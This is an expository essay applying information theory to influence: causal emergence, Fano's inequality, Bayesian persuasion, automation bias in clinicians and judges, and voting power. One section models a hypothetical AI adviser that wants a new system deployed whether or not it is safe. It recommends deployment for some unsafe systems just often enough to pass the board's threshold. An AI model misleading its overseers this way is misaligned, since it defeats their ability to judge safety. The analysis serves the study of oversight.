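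We can group the first seven states into macrostate A and call the eighth state B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter starts the system in A and B equally often, the next macrostate has 1 bit of entropy, and the starting macrostate completely determines the next one. The effective information rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, although the description is less detailed.

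Aaronson's *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* gives a version without randomness, in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. The numbers are again 0.54 bits and 1 bit. In both versions, the only useful fact about the starting state is whether it was the eighth, which has a probability of one in eight and therefore 0.54 bits of entropy.

The two calculations use different experiments. If the experimenter makes the eight states equally likely, the system starts in the eighth state one time in eight. If the experimenter instead makes A and B equally likely, the system starts in the eighth state half the time and in each of the other seven one time in fourteen. We can apply either distribution to both descriptions.

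| How often the experimenter uses each state | Information between micro-states | Information between macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| The eighth half the time, the others one time in fourteen each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Coarse-graining makes no difference in either row. The apparent gain comes from comparing the top left number with the bottom right one, so the change in the distribution of interventions accounts for all of it.

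The two descriptions tie here because the seven grouped states behave identically. In another of Hoel's examples, the seven states differ in where they tend to lead. The effective information is 0.81 bits for the micro-states and 1 bit for the same two macrostates. But if we start the system in the eighth state half the time and divide the other half evenly among the rest, the micro-states carry about 1.15 bits, while the macrostates still carry 1. With the distributions matched, the detailed description carries more information because it also gives some indication of which of the seven states will come next.

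The gain can depend heavily on how many microstates share a macrostate. In a version of the first example with 1,000 states, 999 of which jump at random among themselves, the effective information of the microstates is about 0.011 bits. The macrostates behave exactly as before and still have 1 bit. Hoel notes that the microstates' value approaches zero as the number of states grows.

### Codes and channel capacity

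Hoel supported the theory with an analogy to Shannon's channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. In one example, a channel has four inputs and four outputs. Each of the first three inputs produces one of the first three outputs at random, and the fourth input always produces the fourth output. A sender who treats all four inputs as different symbols tries to send 2 bits at a time, but only 0.81 bits get through on average. A sender who treats the first three inputs as a single symbol sends 1 bit at a time without error, so a twelve-bit message arrives intact but takes twelve uses of the channel rather than six.

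The second sender uses the channel better, but the channel's capacity is 1 bit for both senders, because the first three inputs are interchangeable and the fourth can always be told apart from them. Grouping the first three does not raise that capacity, and Hoel accepts that the capacity of the full channel bounds what a causal model can achieve.

In general, a coarse description of a system cannot carry more information than a detailed one if each uses the distribution that suits it best. We can apply the coarse description's best distribution to the micro-states too, and the data-processing inequality then gives the micro-states at least as much information. The coarse description can therefore carry more information only if the detailed one has to use a distribution that does not suit it, such as the uniform distribution in the definition of effective information.

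### Which comparison is fair?

Aaronson called the gain "a normalization issue". He argued that a fair comparison must derive the probabilities of the macrostates from those of the microstates, as the proof of the data-processing inequality assumes. The microstate is then always at least as useful for prediction as the macrostate. Aaronson did not deny that large-scale explanations are useful. He gave the example of scratching his nose because it itched, an explanation that a physicist who believes the nose is made of particles has no reason to reject.

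Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, disputed that causal power increases at the large scale, because every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on some microstate, and the same physical change occurs under either description. He thought Hoel had found a useful way to identify descriptions that make prediction and intervention easier. In his view, the emergence is a matter of explanation, since only our description of the system changes.

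In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replied to Aaronson that matching the distributions leads to absurd results. Suppose we want to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb. If the probabilities of "up" and "down" had to come from a uniform distribution over micro-states, the answer would depend on how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. People who test a switch just try both positions. According to Hoel, applying the large-scale distribution to the micro-states is no better, because it treats the detailed model as if it were a coarse one. He also pointed out that effective information is defined using a uniform distribution, so any other choice gives a different measure.

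The light switch is a good reason to choose the probabilities at the scale of the experiment, but a weaker reason to compare the results of two different experiments and credit the difference to the description. Someone who flips a switch up half the time also puts its atoms into some "up" arrangement half the time. A complete record of those arrangements would contain at least as much information about the bulb as the switch's position does. Hoel wrote that causal emergence is possible as long as the distributions can differ between scales, so he and Aaronson agree on where the gain comes from but disagree about whether allowing that difference is legitimate.

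For an adviser, the only distribution to use is the observer's probabilities for the possible messages, which are the same whether the observer describes the world by its particles or by the board's decision. The inequality I(A;M) ≤ I(A;S) compares the two descriptions under those probabilities, and causal emergence does not violate it. A different distribution might let the message share more bits with the decision, but never more than k.

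Effective information is still useful because, unlike I(A;M), it measures how strongly the decision depends on the adviser's answer regardless of how often the adviser says no. Suppose the directors always obey, and an observer is 99% sure that the adviser will say yes. The answer then shares only 0.081 bits with the decision, but an experimenter who tried yes and no equally often would find 1 bit of effective information.

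Hoel conceded that nobody had proved effective information was the unique or best measure of causation, but he thought critics should look for a better measure that does not show the effect. *Consilience in Causation*, a later paper by Comolatti and Hoel, examined more than a dozen measures from different fields. All of them showed gains at the large scale under some conditions, and effective information was the most conservative. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one formula. It does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which limits mutual information but not, for example, the probability that one state leads to another. In the eight-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7, while A leads to A with certainty.

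### The normalised measure and the 2025 revision

Effective information is an absolute number of bits, but it also has a normalised form called effectiveness. For a system with n states,

effectiveness = effective information / log₂ n.

In the eight-state example, the micro-states have an effectiveness of 0.54/3, or 0.18, and the macrostates have an effectiveness of 1. Authors do not always distinguish effectiveness from effective information. Dewhurst, for example, gives 0.18 as the effective information of the same eight states. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems (2023)*, a survey of the field, uses the abbreviation "Eff" for the normalised form.

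Effectiveness resembles the uncertainty coefficient, but it divides by log₂ n instead of the outcome's entropy. Log₂ n is the entropy of the starting state, since the experimenter uses all n states equally often. In Hoel's random version of the eight-state system, both entropies are 3 bits, so both ratios are 18%. In Aaronson's version, the effectiveness is again 18%, but the uncertainty coefficient is 100%. The starting state completely determines the next one, so knowing it removes all 0.54 bits of the outcome's entropy.

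*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory and made the normalised form central. It acknowledged the criticism of the uniform distribution and said that a theory of causal emergence should not have to rely on that distribution. The peer-reviewed version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), explains that the factor log₂ n made it hard to compare causation across scales. The revised measure is determinism plus specificity minus 1, which equals effectiveness. Determinism is highest when each state has only one possible successor, and specificity is highest when the system's next states are spread evenly over all the possibilities.

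Hoel illustrates the change with eight states in two blocks of four, where the system never leaves the block it starts in. Suppose the system is equally likely to move to any of the four states in its block. Knowing the starting micro-state then lets us predict only which block the next state is in, so the effective information is 1 bit. Treating each block as a macrostate also gives 1 bit, so the original theory finds no emergence, but the effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1.

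This time the distribution is the same at both scales, so the comparison meets Aaronson's condition. Using all eight micro-states equally often also means using the two blocks equally often. The gain follows from the rule for fractions, because grouping the states cuts the entropy by two thirds, from 3 bits to 1, without losing any of the shared information. The uncertainty coefficient also rises from 33% to 100%, because the starting state and the outcome have equal entropies here.

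Hoel then makes each state increasingly likely to stay the same, until no state ever changes. The effectiveness of the micro-states rises to 1, so grouping them no longer increases it. Their effective information rises to 3 bits, while the two blocks still carry only 1 bit. Coarse-graining now discards two thirds of both the information and the entropy, so the fraction stays the same.

The revised theory is consistent with the data-processing inequality because a normalised measure can rise while the number of bits stays the same or falls. Hoel makes the further claim that a higher fraction amounts to an additional causal contribution, even when the large-scale behaviour follows entirely from the small-scale rules. Dewhurst's earlier objection still applies, since grouping the states changes nothing in the system.

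Removing the size of the system from the measure also has a drawback, which Hoel had pointed out in 2016. Suppose a two-position switch turns one bulb on and off, and a 256-position dial sets another bulb to any of 256 brightness levels. Both controls have an effectiveness of 1, because each position produces its own result every time. But the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8.

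## How many bits it takes to settle one decision

An adviser also needs more bits to settle a decision when there are more options. If the decision depends only on the adviser's message, it can't have more outcomes than there are possible messages. One bit allows two messages, which is enough for "deploy" and "refuse". If the board adds a limited trial and a three-month delay, the adviser needs two bits. Settling a choice among n options takes log₂ n bits, rounded up to a whole number. Each extra bit doubles the number of options the message can cover, so twenty bits cover more than a million.

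### Rare options need messages too

The entropy of a choice can be well below the number of bits needed to settle it. Suppose the adviser will favour one of four options, and an observer gives the first a probability of 85% and each of the others 5%. The entropy is about 0.85 bits, less than that of a fair coin toss. But a one-bit message can pick out only two of the four options, so at least 10% of the time the adviser cannot indicate the one it favours. It needs two bits to settle the decision in every case.

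Entropy is an average, so it is a practical guide only over many decisions. The adviser could send 0 for the likely option and 10, 110 or 111 for the rest, which takes 1.25 binary digits on average. If it encoded a long series of such choices together, it could bring the average as close to 0.85 as it liked. A board that makes one decision doesn't benefit from this averaging. A limit meant to stop the adviser from choosing freely among four options has to be below two bits, whatever the entropy.

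### Allowing for mistakes

An adviser might be content to get its way most of the time. Fano's inequality gives the minimum amount of information this requires. Suppose someone hears the message, guesses which of n results the decision will have, and is wrong with probability e. Then

H(M|A) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The right side counts what the guesser still needs to learn. Finding out whether the guess was right takes at most h(e) bits on average. Only if it was wrong does the guesser also need to know which of the other n − 1 results occurred.

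With two possible results, the last term is zero, because a wrong guess leaves only one alternative. The message must therefore share at least H(M) − h(e) bits with the decision. For a decision with even odds and a 5% error rate, that is 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. A 1% error rate requires at least 0.92 bits. With four equally likely options, a 5% error rate requires at least 1.63 bits.

Nobody can send 0.71 of a binary digit, so a single decision still takes a whole one. An adviser can use fewer bits per decision when it encodes many decisions together. Suppose it has a preferred result for each of 100 independent decisions, and to everyone else each preference looks like a fair coin toss. If it can tolerate five failures on average, it needs at least 72 bits. With only 50 bits, it could settle half of the decisions and leave the others to chance, with about 25 failures. A code that spreads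 the mistakes over the whole series could do better, but no code can bring the average below about 11.

### When the decider does not always obey

Suppose the decider follows the message with probability q and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The coin agrees with the message half the time, so the decision matches the message with probability (1 + q)/2. If the adviser is equally likely to send either answer, the numbers are as follows.

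| Probability of following the message, q | Decision matches the message | Bits shared, I(A;M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.03 |

The decision has one bit of entropy in every row, so the last column is also the fraction of entropy removed. This fraction understates how often the adviser gets the decision it wants. If the decider follows the message half the time, the adviser gets that decision three times out of four, but the message removes only 19% of the entropy. For small q, the number of shared bits is about 0.72q², so halving how often the decider follows the message cuts the bits to roughly a quarter.

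The middle column instead overstates the adviser's power, because a powerless adviser would still get its preferred result half the time. The most direct measure of power here is q, the share of decisions that the message determines. In the last row, an auditor could correctly report that the advice removed 3% of the uncertainty, even though the adviser determines one decision in five.

### Persuading a careful decider

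A more careful decider considers what a message reveals and acts on it only if the evidence is good enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far someone can steer such a person. In their model, a sender chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly. The receiver, who knows how the sender designed the investigation, revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence) and takes the action that is best for her.

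In the main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate test. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. In the model, an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

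On average, the test reduces her uncertainty about a defendant's guilt by only about 0.28 bits. Her uncertainty starts at 0.88 bits. It falls to zero for the 40% of defendants whom the test clears but rises to 1 bit for the 60% whom it incriminates, so the average afterwards is 0.6 bits. A fully accurate test would remove all 0.88 bits and produce half as many convictions.

The test makes the verdict less predictable. Acquittal was certain before, so the verdict's entropy was zero, but it is now 0.97 bits for anyone who hasn't seen the test result. The before-and-after reduction in entropy is therefore negative, even though the prosecutor has gained a great deal. The judge has gained nothing, because she is still right about 70 of the 100 defendants. She used to acquit all 70 innocent people correctly, and now she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30.

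A longer report would not help the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can always do as well by recommending an action, which the receiver then takes. The proof merges results that lead to the same action into one message. If convicting is the judge's best choice after one laboratory finding and also after another, it is still her best choice when she knows only that one of the two occurred. The sender therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, so one bit is enough when the decision is binary.

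This argument assumes that the receiver maximises her expected payoff. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) points out that recommending actions may not be enough when receivers have other attitudes to risk. The sender then needs at most as many signals as there are states of the world, so two are still enough when a defendant is either guilty or innocent.

The model also gives the sender an unusual advantage, because the judge can rely on an honest report. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in this model as in any alternative communication game. The 60% conviction rate is therefore also a ceiling for a prosecutor who could distort or hide the results, provided that the judge takes that possibility into account.

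### When a limit on messages costs something

A limit on the number of signals matters to a sender only if it is lower than both the number of actions and the number of states, so *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) analyzes only such cases. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) notes that a sender with at least as many signals as actions can recommend every action directly.

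Suppose the board must choose one of four office sites, each equally likely to be the best. The adviser knows which one is best and wants the board to choose it. The adviser succeeds every time with two bits but at most half the time with one, because one bit can lead the board to at most two of the sites. A pricing decision can have many more options. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) models a seller who sets a price after receiving one of a fixed number of signals about how much a buyer values the item. If hundreds of prices are possible, an adviser with only a few bits cannot recommend each of them.

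One could also limit how much a message reveals instead of how long it is. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) reduced the sender's payoff in proportion to the uncertainty a signal is expected to remove, and showed that their earlier method for finding the best signal still works. Suppose each bit about guilt reduces the prosecutor's payoff by the value of one conviction. His best test then carries only 0.18 bits, over a third less than before, but the judge still convicts 54% of defendants, a drop of only a tenth. The test uses fewer bits because it clears a few guilty people, who make up about 7% of those acquitted.

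### The deployment decision

Suppose the board's directors think there is a 70% chance that the new system is safe, and will deploy it only if they become at least 90% sure. The adviser can find out whether the system is safe, but wants it deployed either way. The directors know this, and know the rule the adviser uses to choose its answers.

If the adviser always told the truth, the board would deploy 70% of the time. The adviser can raise this to 78% by saying yes whenever the system is safe and also in about 26% of the cases in which it is not. A yes then makes the directors 90% sure that the system is safe, which is just enough for them to deploy it.

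| How sure the board must be | How often it deploys | Chance that an unsafe system gets a yes | Bits the answer carries about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 58% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 78% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 99% | 71% | 2.4% | 0.82 |

The answer is one binary digit in every row, and the board always follows it. A stricter board leaves the adviser less room to mislead, because the same digit must carry more information about safety for the adviser to get any system deployed. Limiting the length of the answer adds nothing to this protection. The protection also depends on the directors understanding how the adviser chooses its answers. If they believe every yes, the adviser can say yes to every system, safe or not.

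### How often people follow short advice

Real deciders neither obey completely nor calculate like the judge in the model. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports an experiment that comes close to the case of a one-bit adviser. Participants chose one of two options, and an AI system then always recommended the other. When the researchers presented the system neutrally, participants switched away from a correct first choice 24.2% of the time and from a wrong one 26.3% of the time, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. When the researchers presented the system as socially perceptive, the rates rose to 32.3% and 39.4%, although the recommendation did not get any longer.

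If people also keep their first choice whenever the advice agrees with it, q is about 0.25 in the neutral condition. A recommendation equally likely to favour either option would then carry only about 0.05 bits of information about the final decision, even though it would determine one decision in four.

Influence is harder to measure in medicine because a doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI system might have made it anyway. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised experiment with 228 physicians in its final analysis, unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment for complex sepsis cases only 47.1% of the time. Many physicians who received bad advice would therefore have chosen a suboptimal treatment even if they had ignored it.

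Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, dealt with this problem by running their assistant in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some of them. Thirteen family physicians in Spain carried out 260 simulated consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not, after statistical adjustment. The best estimate of the suggestion's influence is therefore 17 percentage points rather than 56, and this difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped physicians include a correct diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others. One of the researchers works for the company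 that makes the assistant.

A larger effect appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in this group and 90.5% in the other. If the flawed recommendations account for the whole gap, they lowered accuracy on those three cases by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

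Another short message can undo part of the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians faced a similar task with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group.

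*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale. The scale has seven categories, so a suggestion fits into three bits. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists had good reason to trust the system by then, so these figures may show how people respond to an adviser with a good record rather than to any short message.

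### Whether a shorter message persuades less

A one-bit adviser cannot give reasons or cite sources. If people follow advice mainly because of the reasons or sources given with it, a limit on bits might still reduce the adviser's influence by lowering q.

Some evidence supports this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions first alone and then with help from a language model. Physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. Physicians also adopted correct advice more often when it had a citation (77% against 34%), and across all 736 responses, changes for the better outnumbered those for the worse by nearly five to one. But advice with a supporting citation may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the citations may not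 explain the whole difference.

Other experiments found that advice strongly affected decisions without any reasons attached, or that adding reasons made little difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were also wrong 66.0% of the time and participants recruited online 75.5% of the time. A control group without suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference well within chance.

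People may also follow advice they distrust. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject 21 recommendations, of which 11 were wrong. After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations on average, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones, counting missing responses as rejections, as the researchers did. By these figures, knowing whether a recommendation was correct removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty about whether a participant accepted it.

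A correct judgement doesn't always lead to a correct decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose a treatment plan that followed the estimate.

### Bail recommendations

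Field evidence from American courts suggests one reason people might act on a recommendation that gives them no new information. In Kentucky, a court officer would phone a judge soon after an arrest and could mention whether an algorithm had rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation depended only on the risk level, so a judge who knew the level learned nothing more about the defendant from it. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

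*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 of these cases, comparing defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the law took effect. Albright adjusts for the possibility that some judges did not use the risk levels until the law made officers report them. After this adjustment, the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to release defendants without money bail in cases near the cut-off.

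Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits another offence, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Bayesian persuasion leaves out this kind of influence because the sender in that model can't affect the receiver's payoffs. Its upper limit on persuasion therefore doesn't apply to an adviser whose approval also protects the decider from blame. For example, the directors might deploy a system they privately doubt if they expect to be able to blame the adviser afterwards.

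Judges still often did not follow the recommendations. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the risk tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. This does not necessarily contradict Albright's result, because the two studies measure different outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which examines a similar two-way recommendation in Dane County, Wisconsin, notes that a judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond does not determine whether the defendant goes free. For instance, some people pay the bail. A recommendation can therefore change many bail decisions but have much less effect on who stays in jail.

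The brief also found that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, which an average can hide. Suppose half the judges always follow a one-bit recommendation and the other half always toss a coin. An observer who doesn't know which judge has the case sees an average q of 0.5, and hearing the recommendation removes 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the decision. For an observer who knows the judge, it removes one bit in half the cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. An adviser with the same knowledge could tell in advance which decisions its one bit would settle.

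## How few ballots settle a vote

The result of a group's yes-or-no vote is a macrovariable computed from the ballots, and it has at most one bit of entropy however many people vote. Nine directors can cast their ballots in 512 ways, half of which give a majority for deployment and half a majority against.

Suppose eight of the nine directors have voted, four for deployment and four against. The ninth director's ballot settles the decision, and if she always follows an adviser's one-bit answer, that answer settles it. If the first eight had split five to three, her ballot would have made no difference. A voter is pivotal when changing that one ballot would change the result.

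### One ballot among many

To see how often this happens in larger groups, we can assume that every voter tosses a fair coin and that the number of voters, n, is odd. A voter is pivotal whenever the other n − 1 ballots are tied. On the board, the other eight ballots have 256 equally likely patterns, and 70 of them contain exactly four yeses, so each director has a 27% chance of being pivotal.

In a larger group, the number of yeses among the other voters closely follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread, is about √n/2. A tie is the most likely count, and its probability is roughly the height of the curve at its centre, 1/(σ√(2π)). Substituting √n/2 for σ gives

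P(pivotal) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

A pivotal ballot always matches the result, and any other ballot matches it half the time. A voter is therefore in the same position as an adviser whom the decider does not always obey, with q now the chance of being pivotal, and the number of shared bits is again about q²/(2 ln 2). If X is the ballot and M is the result,

I(X;M) ≈ 1/(πn ln 2).

| Voters | Chance of being pivotal | Bits one ballot shares with the result |
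|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 0.055 |
| 1,001 | 2.5% | 0.00046 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.08% | 0.00000046 |

These bits are for an observer who knows none of the other ballots. For someone who knows that the others are tied, the last ballot shares a full bit with the result, and for someone who knows that they are not tied, it shares nothing. The conditional mutual information is the average of the two:

I(X;M|other ballots) = P(pivotal) × 1 + (1 − P(pivotal)) × 0 = P(pivotal).

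With 1,001 voters, that is 0.025 bits, or 55 times what the ballot reveals on its own. The figures differ because the effect of one ballot depends on the others, as it did with the parity of the twenty digits. Together, the ballots share one bit with the result, since they determine it. But if we measure each ballot separately and add up the amounts, we get only about 0.46 bits in any large electorate. We can find the other 0.54 bits only by considering ballots in combination.

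We can also count the ballots one at a time and measure how much information each adds about the outcome, given those before it. By the chain rule, these amounts sum to exactly one bit. The first of 1,001 ballots adds 0.00046 bits. The last adds 0.025 bits on average, because it adds a full bit in 2.5% of elections and nothing in the rest.

### Two thousand ballots in a million

A small group that votes together has far more power than its members have separately. Suppose a million people vote, 2,000 of them (0.2%) have agreed to vote yes, and the other 998,000 toss coins. The gap between yes and no among the coin-tossers has a standard deviation of about 1,000 votes. The no side wins only if the coin-tossers favour it by more than 2,000 votes, which happens about 2.3% of the time, so the group gets its way about 97.7% of the time.

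If the 2,000 voters instead follow an adviser who is equally likely to say yes or no, the adviser's one-bit answer shares about 0.84 bits with the result, even though the other 998,000 voters never hear it. The group needed for this grows only with the square root of the electorate, so among 100 million coin-tossers, a group of 20,000 would win just as often.

Majority rule is only one way to combine ballots. Kahn, Kalai and Linial (1988), in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, showed how far any rule can resist control by small groups. They defined a coalition's influence as the probability that the result is still open after everyone else has voted by tossing a fair coin. In the million-voter election, the 2,000 voters have an influence of about 95.4%. Their influence towards yes, which is the amount by which they can raise the chance of a yes, is 47.7 percentage points.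 Their influence towards no is the same, and the two add up to the total.

Their main theorem is that if a rule gives a yes with probability p of at most one half, then at least one voter has an influence of at least C × p × log n / n, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on n or the rule. For a balanced rule, earlier work guaranteed only a voter with an influence of about 1/n, so the theorem improves the bound by a factor of log n.

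By applying the theorem repeatedly, Kahn and colleagues obtained a result about coalitions. For any rule that gives a yes half the time, and any function ω(n) that grows without limit, some coalition of about n × ω(n)/log n voters has an influence towards yes of 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) approaches zero as n grows. In a large electorate, this coalition can make a yes almost certain. Since ω(n) can grow more slowly than log n, the coalition's share of the electorate can shrink towards zero as n grows. The same is true for no, though possibly with a different coalition.

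The theorem guarantees that some such coalition exists, but most groups of that size may have little influence. It describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no specific number for a board of nine. It also doesn't imply that every rule is as easy to control as majority rule. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* cites a rule by Ben-Or and Linial under which every voter's influence is of the order of log n / n. One such rule divides a million voters into 62,500 groups of 16 and passes a proposal if at least one group supports it unanimously. If every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, the proposal passes about 61% of the time. Each voter is pivotal about once in 85,000 votes, compared with once in 1,250 under majority rule, but any one of the groups can still force a yes with its 16 votes.

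A voting rule by Ajtai and Linial resists coalitions better than majority rule does. According to *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), biasing it requires bribing on the order of n/log² n of n voters, while about √n are enough under majority rule. No rule can require more than the order of n/log n, and nobody knows whether any rule reaches this limit.

The condition that the rule is roughly balanced also matters. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (2024) constructs rules that very rarely give a yes, and under which even a coalition of nearly half the voters can barely raise the chance of a yes. A company could use such a rule to protect itself against a small group that wants deployment, but then it would hardly ever deploy anything.

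### When voters lean or swing together

Voters have settled preferences and respond to the same news, prices and candidates, so their votes don't behave like coin tosses. If they did, the winner of an election with a million voters would typically lead by about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, and a landslide would almost never happen.

The 2,000 voters can lose if the other 998,000 lean even slightly against them. If each of the others independently votes no with a probability of 51%, "no" leads among them by about 20,000 votes on average. The 2,000 fixed ballots offset only a tenth of that lead, and chance variation of about 1,000 votes is too small to make up the rest.

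Suppose instead that voters' choices are correlated, so that the level of support among the 998,000 is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. With the 2,000 ballots added, yes wins if that level is above about 49.9%. The ballots therefore raise the chance of a yes from 50% to about 50.5%, compared with 97.7% under the coin-toss assumption.

A shared swing also makes ties much rarer. The chance of being pivotal is then about 5/n, or one in 200,000 for a million voters, because the results are spread over a fifth of all possible counts. The chance now falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, which can affect the design of a federal council. If each region's representative casts all of its votes as a block, then to give citizens of every region equal power, a region's weight must be proportional to the square root of its population under the coin-toss assumption, but to the population itself if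 voters swing together.

### Measuring a voter's power in bits

The Penrose–Banzhaf index, the standard measure of voting power, is the proportion of all possible combinations of the other ballots in which a voter's ballot decides the outcome. It depends only on the voting rule. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The largest shareholder decides the outcome in three of the four combinations of the others' ballots. Each of the other two decides it in one, so the holder of 1 vote has as much power as the holder of 49.

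The index measures a voter's influence, not a share of a fixed prize. In *Voting Power: A Story of Misreinvention*, Felsenthal and Machover criticise researchers who have confused the two. Among 1,001 voters who each decide by coin toss, the indices add up to about 25, whereas shares of a whole would add up to 1.

In *Voting power* (2010), Diskin and Koppel proposed a measure that can also account for how people actually vote. They distinguish a voter's control from the voter's informativeness. Control, I(X;M|other ballots), is the average uncertainty about the result that remains after everyone else has voted. Informativeness, I(X;M), is the average uncertainty removed when only that voter has voted.

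If every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, a voter's control equals their Penrose–Banzhaf index. A director on the board of nine has an index of 0.27, and so 0.27 bits of control, but an informativeness of only 0.055 bits. In a later chapter, *The Measurement of Voting Power as a Special Case*, Diskin and Koppel describe their definition of political power as a generalisation of Banzhaf's.

The measures differ when voters' choices depend on one another. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority. Ann is equally likely to vote yes or no, Ben always votes as she does, and Carl decides by tossing a coin.

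| Member | Penrose–Banzhaf index | Control in bits | Informativeness in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Carl | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The index is the same for all three because the rule treats them alike. Carl never affects the result, and his informativeness is zero. Ann's ballot and Ben's ballot each reveal the whole result, but neither voter has any control, because the result is already known from the other's ballot. Control therefore does not capture Ann's power if Ben is copying her. It would also be zero for a director who always votes yes, even in a four-to-four split, because her ballot is never uncertain. The index is the better guide to what a voter could do, while Diskin and Koppel's measures describe what can be learned from the observed pattern of voting.

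### The draw in Virginia

A single bit can decide much more than one seat, as a state election in Virginia shows. In November 2017, the Republican David Yancey and the Democrat Shelly Simonds contested the 94th district of the House of Delegates. According to MPR News' *Random drawing scheduled to break tie in disputed House race* (2017), Yancey first appeared to have won by ten votes, but a recount put Simonds ahead by one. A three-judge court then accepted the Yancey campaign's argument that a disputed ballot was a vote for him, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each, according to Metro Weekly.

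On 4 January 2018, election officials put each candidate's name in a film canister and drew one from a bowl (WGBH, *Virginia Republican David Yancey wins tie-breaking drawing*, 2018). Yancey won. *Political control of House will come down to lucky draw* (Lazarus, 2017) had reported that a win for Yancey would keep the Republicans in the majority, 51 to 49, while a win for Simonds would give each party 50 seats and force them to share power. After the draw, *Luck of the draw helps Republicans hold Virginia House* (Associated Press, 2018) cautioned that Simonds could still ask for another recount and that a second close race was in court.

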